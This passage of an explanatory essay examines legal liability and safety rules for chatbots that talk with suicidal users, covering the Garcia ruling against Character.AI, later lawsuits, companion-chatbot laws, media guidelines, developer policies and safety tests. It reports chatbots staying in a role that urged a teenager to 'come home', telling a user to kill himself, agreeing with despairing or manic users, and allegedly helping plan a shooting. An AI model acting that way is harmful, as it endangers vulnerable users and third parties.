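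Calvert thought in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025) that extensive precedent supported the company's claim that courts consistently dismiss such suits. The words alleged in the Osbourne cases were also more explicit than the chatbot's request that the user come home.

But the court in *McCollum*, a case that favors the company, relied partly on the fact that a recording can't call on a particular listener to act at a particular time. The chatbot answered one boy's question about what he might do "right now", so under *McCollum*'s reasoning the medium does make a difference.

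### What the judge decided

In her May 2025 order, Judge Anne Conway first considered the company's argument that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. She didn't discuss the Osbourne cases.

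Conway added in a footnote that the chatbot itself has no rights because it isn't a person. She cited a 1983 decision about Blackie, a cat whose owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech. *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) explains that Garcia's lawyers had brought up the case, and that the company thought it irrelevant because it didn't concern listeners.

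The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared the Characters to the people a player meets in a video game and to other users of a social network. Conway replied that the company had to explain how the Characters were like them. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through features such as plot and dialogue, as books and plays do.

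Judge Conway found more help in a 2024 opinion by Justice Barrett about social media companies. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. If the company instead asks an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful", Barrett wondered whether any human being has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

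Conway had only refused to end the case on free speech grounds before seeing any evidence. Garcia's lawyer overstated her decision by calling it the first ruling that AI chat is not speech, and the Courthouse News headline made a similar claim.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product, because Florida holds makers strictly liable for defective products, even if they took reasonable care. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products. She followed a Florida case about a Lyft driver who had hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app distracted him. That court called the app a product because the claim concerned a flaw in the app, not the information in it. Conway likewise allowed Garcia's product claims so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions" within it.

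Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the Characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and a row of dots that imitated typing. She also complained about content, including what the Characters said about sex and suicide.

| Claim | Ruling | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | Allowed in part | How the company designed the app |
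| Negligence | Allowed | Whether releasing the app created a foreseeable risk |
| Failure to warn | Allowed | Whether a warning would have led his mother to act |
| Deceptive trade practices | Allowed | Whether Characters passed themselves off as real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | What the company gained from his fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | How outrageous the conduct was, and whom it was directed at |

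Conway's reasoning on negligence resembles the California court's in the case about the radio station's car chase. A company that creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to reduce it. The maker of a dangerous app would have this duty even if the app never used the word "you".

Conway dismissed only the emotional distress claim, which was also the only claim for which it mattered whom the conduct was directed at. She dismissed it mainly because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact before they call conduct outrageous, and everything in this case had happened through a phone or another device. She added that even outrageous conduct would have been directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who wasn't present. Requiring physical contact would defeat most claims about cruel messages, including a claim about a message that told its reader to die.

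### Can a court separate the app from its words?

The law professor Eric Goldman thinks Conway's distinction between design and expression is an illusion. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that designing an app is a form of expression. It also points out that a court may be unable to order age checks if the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them.

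Conway's distinction works better for some features than for others. One test is whether a complaint would still make sense if the Characters' words had been entirely different. Complaints about a missing age check, or about typing dots that make a program look like a person, pass this test. But a Character's claim to be human consists only of words, so a complaint about it is about content.

It is unclear how the test applies to the feature that may have mattered most in Sewell's case, the chatbot's staying in character. Making a chatbot drop its role when a user mentions suicide is a choice about both its design and what it says. Conway didn't have to settle this. She wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, and that reasoning would have let Garcia's lawyers present the last messages to a jury as the result of a bad design.

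### Settlement and bankruptcy

In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the agreement covered lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court closed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finish the settlement or reopen the case.

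They took much longer. Moen reports that a California court approved a wider settlement with many families in July, and that Garcia's side dismissed the case on 15 October 2026 "with prejudice", meaning they can't bring it again. The terms aren't in the court record.

Three days earlier, Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer for it. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

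No judge or jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death. The settlement is weak evidence either way, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, as Paladin's insurers apparently did. Other courts can consider Conway's order, but they don't have to follow it.

### Other conversations, other frames

In February 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on a Minnesota man whose chatbot girlfriend on the app Nomi told him to kill himself. He had steered the role-play there to see what the chatbot would do, and never intended to obey. A representative of the app's maker said the company didn't want to censor the chatbot's "language and thoughts". The Nomi chatbot's words were far more explicit than the Daenerys chatbot's, but the man was in much less danger. A filter that looked only for explicit commands would have caught his conversation and missed the more dangerous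 one.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, a California couple allege that their 16-year-old son's conversations with ChatGPT mixed a supposedly fictional purpose with a real crisis.

Some newer cases involve adults. In March 2026, a father in Florida sued Google, alleging that Gemini had acted as his adult son's wife and presented death as a way for the two to be together. Google described the conversations as a long fantasy role-play and said that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis line many times. If both accounts are accurate, Gemini broke character more than once and then resumed the role. That is better than never breaking character, but a user can easily dismiss the referral as an interruption and take the character's next line as the real answer.

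Other lawsuits involve users who were not role-playing. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a suit by a Canadian mother over her daughter's death. Like the student who got Gemini's message, these users were addressed directly, with no fictional character involved. But Gemini's message was an unprompted insult, which is different from a chatbot agreeing with a user. Goldman notes that generative AI tends to tell people what they want to hear, and someone in despair may want to hear that they are right.

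### A shooting at Florida State University

One dispute concerns harm to people other than the user. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University, and a woman whose husband died there says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the company can't use the First Amendment to protect its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

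This case is closer to *Hit Man* than to the Osbourne cases, because the widow alleges practical help. OpenAI, unlike Paladin, hasn't conceded that it intended to help criminals. But Paladin knew nothing about Perry, while ChatGPT was responding to what one man typed.

Volokh's exception for speakers who know that their few listeners are likely to commit a crime is hard to apply when a program has processed a user's messages and no employee has read them. A company could protect itself by never looking if only an employee's knowledge counts, but if everything in the logs counts, the company would "know" about millions of private troubles and bad jokes. A court could reasonably choose a standard in between, such as treating the company as knowing what its safety systems had flagged.

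### Protected expression or a faulty product?

The civil liberties group FIRE supported Character Technologies when it tried to appeal immediately against Conway's order. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge, and says the order broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the order, and Goldman calls it plainly wrong, arguing that words strung together are speech.

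These critics have a strong argument about consequences. If a chatbot's output were not speech, a state could perhaps ban chatbots from criticising its governor or explaining how to get an abortion, and no user could object. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment protects AI output largely because people have a right to receive it, whoever or whatever produced it.

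But a right to listen is an awkward defence when the listener is the person who was harmed. Goldman thinks Conway was wrong. Even so, he says he is extremely uncomfortable celebrating the right to receive speech in a case about a boy who was allegedly addicted to it.

Garcia's lawyers argued that words are speech only if somebody means to communicate something by them, and that language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do". The law professor Peter Salib has made a fuller version of this argument. He holds that nobody communicates the sentences a model produces, because its developers neither chose them nor knew what they would be. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, called the app a "psychologically exploitative product" that the company had marketed to children. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026)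 argues that courts should hold chatbot makers accountable.

Both sides' positions have drawbacks. If a chatbot's words mean nothing, it didn't urge Sewell to do anything. Garcia's lawyers could accept this, because a faulty product can cause a death without anyone intending it. The company wanted a court to treat the words as expression but preferred not to say who was expressing anything. Calvert points out that relying on listeners' rights had the advantage of letting the company avoid that question.

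Speech can be protected in general and still lead to liability in a particular case, as KHJ's announcements and Michelle Carter's words on the phone did, so the two sides are closer than they look. A court could hold that the First Amendment covers chatbots and also that a company must take reasonable care over what its chatbot says to a child who has talked of suicide. This would protect political argument better than Conway's approach and give families more than the critics seem willing to give.

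### Whose intention?

Incitement, encouraging suicide and helping with a crime all depend on what the speaker intended. A generated message has at least four possible speakers: the model, the person who wrote the character, the user and the company.

Some philosophers would say that a system has goals if it reliably adapts its words to reach some result, and on that view a model might have something like an intention. But a chatbot continuing a love story needn't be aiming at its reader's death, and no court can fine or imprison it.

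Users can create Characters by supplying a name and a description, but according to Garcia's complaint, the company's programming and training data mostly determine what the Characters say. Someone who describes a Character as a passionate and possessive queen hasn't asked for it to urge anyone to die. Users also influence the replies as they chat, as the man with the Nomi companion did on purpose. That influence can weaken a claim by an adult who was testing the system, but it is a poor reason to blame a 14-year-old for the answer he got.

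That leaves the company. Imagine three companies whose chatbots send a lonely user the same sentence telling him to die:

- The first company instructed its chatbot to urge lonely users to die.
- The second rewarded its chatbot for keeping conversations going, learned from tests that it sometimes agreed with suicidal users, and released it anyway.
- The third tested its chatbot carefully and found nothing wrong.

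The user can't tell the three companies apart by reading the message. The first company intended the harm, although nobody there wrote the sentence, and in England people responsible for the instruction could be guilty of encouraging suicide. The second was reckless, which isn't enough for that offence but might be enough for manslaughter in Massachusetts if the user died. The third may have done nothing wrong, though an American court could still hold it liable if its product was defective.

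Courts are unlikely to find a company's intention in what its chatbot says. They will have to look at the chatbot's instructions, training goals and test results, and at the company's internal warnings. Garcia's complaint cited warnings from Google employees that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, because they tend to assume that someone meant what they are reading. Conway accepted that such warnings could help show that Google knew the product was defective.

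Few companies will resemble the first one, so laws that require intent will seldom apply to chatbots. Most families will have to rely on negligence and product liability claims, which usually failed against film-makers and musicians. These claims may do better against chatbot companies, because a company can test its system's replies and change them before the next conversation, whereas Osbourne couldn't alter a record that a fan had already bought.

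### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have mostly avoided the question of intent by regulating the service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexually explicit content for minors, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* explains. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

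The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like, adaptive responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. A novel can't do this, even if its narrator addresses the reader as "you". The definition therefore concerns address in the broad sense of responding to one person over time, whether or not a message uses the word "you" or urges anything.

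SB 243 also takes account of fiction by exempting a video game chatbot that can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. A jailer in such a game can threaten the player's character without losing the exemption, but the exemption no longer applies if he can also discuss the player's own despair.

The law is less precise about depiction. It requires a protocol to prevent "suicide" content, which could include a sad story that an adult asked for as well as a message telling that adult to die. A cautious company might block both, along with hopeful stories of recovery.

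If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot is AI. It must also remind users it knows are minors at least every three hours. These rules address only the mistake of thinking the chatbot is human. A boy can know that Daenerys is a program and still believe that she is asking him, not Daenero, to come home. A reminder would correct that belief only if it also made clear that the story was over.

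New York has required companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November 2025, and Washington and Oregon passed their own companion chatbot laws in 2026. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. The act would settle by statute some of the questions Conway had to answer by comparing an app to a car and a chair.

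States are also suing under older laws. Moen reports that Florida sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law in June 2026, and that at least six more states filed similar suits on 14 October. No court had ruled on any of these suits by late October. Consumer-protection laws generally cover unfair or misleading business practices, so a state may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT urged a particular person to do anything.

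## What do suicide guidelines and AI developers' rules require?

California's companion chatbot law requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal content but leaves most of the details to them. Journalists have had much more detailed advice since the 1980s. Suicide researchers wrote it for people describing deaths to a mass audience, so it deals mainly with depiction. AI developers also have to decide what their systems should say to one person who may be in danger.

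### What journalists should leave out

In 2000, the World Health Organization (WHO) first published a guide for journalists on reporting suicide. The fourth version, *Preventing suicide* (2023), warns most strongly against describing the method, because such descriptions make a vulnerable reader more likely to imitate the act. WHO advises editors who decide they must mention a method to do so once, in general terms, in the middle of the story. It also advises journalists to leave out the location, photographs and details of any suicide note.

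Other rules cover prominence, wording and public comments. A newspaper should put the story on an inside page, and a television news programme should hold it until the second or third break. "Increasing suicide rates" is better than "suicide epidemic". News sites should switch off public comments on stories about a particular suicide, or at least moderate them.

These rules apply whatever the journalist intends and whether or not the report uses the word "you", which fits the research on contagion. The rule closest to a ban on urging suicide is that journalists should not present it as a solution to problems. A sympathetic report can break this rule without giving any advice, for instance by saying that a man who died by suicide has finally escaped his debts.

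WHO also warns against articles that present myths about suicide alongside the facts, because studies have found that readers tend to remember the myths. A journalist who quotes a false belief to correct it hasn't asserted it, but readers may still believe it afterward.

The guide recommends stories about people who coped with suicidal thoughts. It also recommends that every report on suicide include information about where to get help, preferably at the beginning. The list of services should be short, because a long one can overwhelm people, and journalists should check regularly that the contact details still work.

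This help information is often the only part of a news report that addresses readers directly and asks them to do something. It usually begins with a condition, such as "if you are struggling", because the newspaper doesn't know which readers are in danger and has to let them identify themselves. WHO therefore doesn't object to direct address itself, and relies on it to offer help.

### What screenwriters should show

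WHO also published a version of *Preventing suicide* in 2019 for people who work in film, television and theatre. WHO warns that suicides on screen, like news reports of suicide, can lead to imitation, and asks writers to avoid showing the act or the method. It recommends including, where possible, characters who cope with distress, look for help or recover, and conveying that change is possible even in desperate circumstances. It also suggests showing warning signs and the value of support from friends and family.

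A screenwriter can follow this advice more easily than a reporter, who can't invent a friend who intervenes in time. But following it could also produce a lot of similar stories. *Anna Karenina* conflicts with several of the recommendations, and few people would want Tolstoy to have added a rescue. The guidance is voluntary, and the words "where possible" leave room for a tragedy.

Here too, direct address is meant to protect the audience. The guide suggests an advisory message before the story starts. In 2018, Netflix added a video to *13 Reasons Why* in which the actors stepped out of character and told viewers that the series might not be right for them if they were struggling. By giving their own names, the actors made clear that "you" meant the real viewer.

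### Young people who talk to each other

The #chatsafe guidelines are for young people who talk about suicide online. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, published them in 2018 and later extended them to self-harm. They cover posting about one's own experience, writing about someone else, running memorial pages and replying to a person who may be suicidal.

The guidelines advise anyone who thinks a friend may be suicidal to ask about it directly, encourage the friend to get help, and contact the emergency services if there is immediate danger. They also advise young people to look after themselves and not to take sole responsibility for another person's safety. This advice depends on what the writer knows about the recipient, and a newspaper almost never has that knowledge. It also assumes that a second-person question can be safe even when it names suicide.

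Jo Robinson and colleagues developed #chatsafe with the Delphi method, in which panels of experts rate proposed advice over several rounds. They recruited one panel of suicide prevention professionals and another of young people, and kept the advice that at least 80% of each panel rated essential or important. This agreement doesn't show that the advice works. In a later study without a control group, young people who saw #chatsafe material said they felt more confident about responding to others, but nobody has shown that #chatsafe prevents deaths.

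### The Vienna subway

Vienna's subway opened in 1978, and suicides there rose sharply in the mid-1980s amid dramatic newspaper coverage. In mid-1987, an Austrian suicide prevention group gave journalists reporting guidelines and campaigned for them to change their coverage. Newspapers soon printed shorter reports, moved them off the front page or didn't report the deaths at all. Gernot Sonneck and colleagues found that suicides and suicide attempts on the subway fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of 1987 and stayed fairly low in the following years.

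The fall was large and quick, but the numbers were small and there was no comparison city. The campaign's timing is also a problem, because people usually introduce measures like this when things are unusually bad, and such periods tend to be followed by better ones anyway. If subway suicides had doubled by chance in early 1987, they would probably have fallen again without any guidelines. The low numbers in later years make pure chance less likely, but they don't rule out the effect of other changes in Vienna.

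Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck (2007) used an interrupted time series of Austrian suicides from 1946 to 2005 and estimated that there were 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines (95% confidence interval 13 to 149). Austria had roughly 2,000 suicides a year at the time, so this is a fall of about 4%, with an interval from under 1% to over 7%. The effect was stronger in regions where the cooperating newspapers had more readers, as one would expect if the newspapers had caused the fall.

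But Austrian suicide rates peaked in 1986, the year before the campaign, and then fell for decades, probably in part because of better treatment for depression and other changes. Analysts have to separate a small effect of the guidelines from this long decline, and their estimate depends on how they model the decline.

The evidence for the guidelines is also less independent than it may look, since Niederkrotenthaler was one of the two lead authors of WHO's 2023 guide. Still, the study of the British coastal site also supports the guidelines, and asking a newspaper to leave out a suicide method shouldn't require a randomised trial, because readers lose very little when that detail is omitted.

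Guidelines needn't reduce reporting on suicide either. Jane Pirkis and colleagues compared Australian coverage in 2000–01 and 2006–07. The government was promoting its own guidelines over this time. The media reported on suicide almost twice as often in 2006–07, and the reports followed the recommendations more closely.

### Promotion on social media

Social media companies have to judge posts by millions of people who have never read WHO's advice. Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram have for years barred posts that "intentionally or unintentionally celebrate or promote" suicide or self-injury, while allowing people to discuss their experiences, including recovery, and look for support.

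The word "unintentionally" makes this rule much broader than the English offence, which requires intent. The difference is reasonable, because Meta removes a post while a court can send its author to prison. The broader rule also lets a moderator remove a sincere but badly judged poem without accusing the poet of intending harm.

Meta bans some depictions of self-harm even when they don't promote it. In 2019 Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm, and later that year it extended the ban to drawings, memes and clips from films. Such an image can break the rules even if the person who posted it was asking for help. Separately, Meta's bullying rules forbid calls for a particular person to injure or kill themselves. That rule depends on whether a message urges such harm and targets a particular person, so it would apply even if the recipient showed no sign of distress.

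### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, a model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor developers who build on OpenAI's models can override it.

The rule also requires the model to watch for indirect signs of danger, such as a user saying that everyone would be better off without them, or mentioning a lost job and then asking where to buy something that could be used for self-harm. The model should respond to these signs as supportively as it would to an open statement of suicidal intent. The shopping question in the second example is ordinary in itself, so the right answer depends almost entirely on what else is known about the person asking.

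OpenAI also says that when someone tells the model they may kill themselves, it should acknowledge what they are feeling, encourage them to contact someone they trust, and give details of crisis services. It shouldn't change the subject, insist that there is plenty to live for, or just say that it isn't a therapist and give a phone number. The phone number matters here as it does in a news report, but OpenAI also expects the model to continue the conversation.

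A different rule covers abuse. By default, the model shouldn't insult people gratuitously, but a user can ask it to. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the approved response compares his receding hairline to a student's fading will to live. The joke is harmless because the professor asked for it and seems cheerful. If he had said a few minutes earlier that he had lost his own will to live, the same joke could be cruel, and the rule on self-harm would take priority.

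OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults that users can change, which explains how far a user's consent goes. An adult can ask the model to tell him his jokes are terrible, but he can't authorize it to urge him to die.

The self-harm rule doesn't specify how to handle a character who urges another character to die. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that ChatGPT should by default refuse to give instructions for suicide but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. He said it would avoid discussing suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing. That December, OpenAI added rules for users under 18 that also restrict first-person violent role-play, even when it is presented as fiction. This restriction is one of the few that depend partly on grammatical person.

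In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition organised around five values, including harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Under the new edition, which has several more pages on context, a model should use what it knows about a user to adjust its replies, but shouldn't generalise too far from it or let it override the details of a request. A story that may be about its author is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

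### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Encouraging suicide isn't on the list, but that doesn't make it acceptable. Claude is supposed to weigh the possible harms, considering factors such as how vulnerable the people involved are and whether they have consented to a risk.

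Under the constitution, Claude should point people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and businesses using Claude can't override this. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal problems, but only if there are no signs of risk. The constitution also treats Claude's lines in a role-play that the user set up as performance, not sincere claims. On this view, which is close to Searle's account of pretending, a cruel character's insult isn't a lie, but it may still be unsafe for the user to hear.

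A firm rule is easier to check because nobody needs to reconstruct how the model weighed creative freedom against danger. If the model encourages self-harm, it has broken OpenAI's rule. Judgement is better suited to fiction, where "encourage" could describe what a villain does to his victim or what the chatbot does to its user. But relying on judgement also gives the model more opportunities to get the balance wrong.

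| Rule | Grammar | Force | Targeting | Knowledge of the recipient | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO on news | No | Only if a report presents suicide as a solution | No | Only that some readers are vulnerable | Private conversations |
| #chatsafe on replying | No | No | Yes, a reply to one person | Yes | What a fictional character may say |
| Meta on promotion | No | Yes, even if unintended | No | No | Who is likely to see the post |
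| Meta on bullying | No | Yes | Yes | No | Cruelty that stops short of a call to die |
| OpenAI on self-harm | No | Yes | No | Yes, including indirect signs | Characters who urge each other |
| OpenAI on abuse | No | No | Yes | Only whether the user asked for it | How to tell when a joke has stopped being one |
| Anthropic's constitution | No | As one consideration | As one consideration | Yes | When to stop telling a story |

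### How chatbots respond in tests

The simplest tests ask a chatbot a single question. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each one. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions and never directly answered the very-high-risk ones. The chatbots were inconsistent on questions between these extremes.

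Tests that use single messages are a poor guide to how a model will behave over a months-long friendship with a user. In results Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of simulated conversations with several turns. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on single messages but only 56% in the longer conversations, so a test limited to single messages would have made the two models look almost equally safe.

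Anthropic also had its models continue real conversations that had already gone badly with an older version of Claude. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 70% of them. The task is harder because models tend to continue a conversation the way it has been going. A chatbot that has played a jealous queen for an hour similarly tends to stay in that role.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced the replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. But clinicians who judged the same reply agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures may be replies on which reasonable experts differ.

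Also in 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in trouble, including one with suicidal thoughts. General assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time and companion chatbots about 22%. The study can't isolate the effect of playing a character, because the companion apps also ran on different models and had different safety systems. But it suggests that ChatGPT's behavior is a poor guide to how companion chatbots behave.

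The largest independent test came in August 2026 from Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots about mental health, to make the simulated users more realistic.

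Transluce found that newer models had become significantly better at responding to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. This is roughly what one would expect from the written rules, since they are clearest about a person who openly says he wants to die and least clear about a fictional character who says the same.

Developers have since widened their own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark built with more than 80 licensed experts, and says that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the benchmark alongside tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. Because a simulated user can't be hurt or helped, all of these tests measure whether a reply looks right to experts, not how it affects the person who reads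 it.

### Can software tell describing from urging?

Companies also scan conversations with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI's moderation tool for developers has a general self-harm category for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, so it can flag both a novel that depicts self-harm and a message that urges someone to do it. Separate categories cover statements of intent and instructions. Meta's classifier, Llama Guard, defines its category more narrowly, as responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm.

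A narrower definition helps only if the software can apply it. The closest research concerns hate speech. In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases, some of which quote a hateful sentence to condemn it. Three of the four classifiers they tested wrongly flagged most of these as hateful. The classifiers' decisions seem to have depended too much on the hateful words and too little on how the writer used them.

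Kristina Gligorić and colleagues (2024) found that newer language models also confuse using harmful words with mentioning them, which can lead moderators to censor people arguing against hatred or misinformation. Explaining the distinction in the model's instructions reduced the errors. But a chatbot's role-play may lack the signs that often reveal a mention, such as quotation marks or phrases like "he wrote that".

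In 2022, Hannah Metzler and colleagues trained models on about 3,200 labelled tweets to separate, for example, stories of coping from reports of suicide deaths. The models did fairly well on most categories and worst on personal accounts of suicidal thoughts and attempts. The categories were based on what a tweet described, so the study doesn't show whether a classifier could tell a description of despair from an attempt to deepen someone's despair. A better test would use pairs of nearly identical passages, one addressed to a character and the other to the user, and would include the earlier conversation, since the difference may appear only there.

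Even a good classifier would make many mistakes with fiction. Suppose that 1,000 users ask for a cruel speech in a story, that 20 of them are in real danger, and that a classifier is right about 95% of each group. These are invented numbers. It would flag 19 of the users in danger and 49 of the others:

19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 28%

Nearly three quarters of the flagged users would be ordinary writers. Refusing to help everyone flagged would seriously hinder those writers, but showing them all a crisis line would barely inconvenience them. Anthropic takes the second approach in Claude's app. When a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, the app displays a banner with sources of help. This avoids having to determine whether the story is really about the user, although a banner is easy to ignore.

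### A novelist and her character

Suppose Anna, an adult, tells a chatbot she is writing a novel. Its main character, Lena, has lost her job and is in despair, and Anna wants a speech in which Lena's mother tells Lena she has ruined everyone's life.

WHO's advice to screenwriters doesn't rule this out. A chatbot following it would leave out any method and avoid making death look like the answer to Lena's problems. It might also suggest adding a neighbour who notices that something is wrong, but Anna is entitled to say that there is no neighbour in her book. On Altman's account, ChatGPT should help. The mother's speech is harsh, in the second person and meant for one vulnerable woman, but that woman is a character.

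If Anna had already written the speech, she could paste it in and ask a model to correct the grammar. OpenAI allows models to edit or translate some sensitive material that they wouldn't write themselves, because the user already has it. This exception doesn't override the rule on self-harm, so it would no longer cover the request if Anna turned out to be in danger.

The chatbot writes the speech. Anna replies that Lena is her.

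Anna may now read the mother's speech as a judgement on her own life. The chatbot had no sign of this when it wrote the speech, so its act was different from that of a person who writes such words to a friend in despair. But if it now added another paragraph in the mother's voice, it would be giving cruel words to someone who had just said they were about her.

Her reply is ambiguous. Many novelists base characters on themselves, and Anna may be describing a bad year that ended long ago. The sensible response is to drop the mother's voice, say that the speech was written for a character and isn't a view of Anna, and ask whether she is having thoughts of suicide now. #chatsafe recommends asking this directly. OpenAI tells its models not to question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse help with something illicit, but that rule doesn't apply here because the question is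 meant to find out whether Anna is safe.

If she says it happened ten years ago and she is well, the chatbot can go back to the novel. According to WHO's advice on interviewing people who have been suicidal, talking about the past can bring back painful feelings even in those who volunteer to do it. The chatbot should therefore pay attention to how she responds to the next scene, and not take one reassuring answer as permission for everything that follows.

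If she says that she feels like Lena tonight, the chatbot should pause the novel. Under OpenAI's rule, it should acknowledge how she feels, tell her that she isn't alone, give her a way to reach a crisis service, and urge her to get help at once if she is in immediate danger. Anthropic's constitution leads to much the same reply, because her vulnerability now outweighs the value of finishing the scene. WHO's guidance was written for the media and adds little here beyond the crisis line and the advice never to present suicide as a solution.

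Anna might insist, perhaps truthfully, that she needs the rest of the speech for her book, and a refusal may annoy her. But OpenAI's rule still applies if she calls the speech fiction, and the book will lose little if she finishes the scene next week. The chatbot could offer to write Lena's answer to her mother instead, but it shouldn't rely on that as a treatment, because hopeful stories had only small effects in the trials.

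The rules give the least guidance if Anna never says that Lena is her. Lena might have Anna's job, live in her town and have lost her father in the same month, all details Anna gave about herself in earlier conversations. The 2026 *Model Spec* tells a model to use such context without reading too much into it, but no rule specifies how many coincidences are enough. A chatbot that asked every novelist whether she was suicidal would be very irritating to use, but with this many coincidences it could reasonably deliver the scene and ask, in its own voice, how close the story is to Anna's life.
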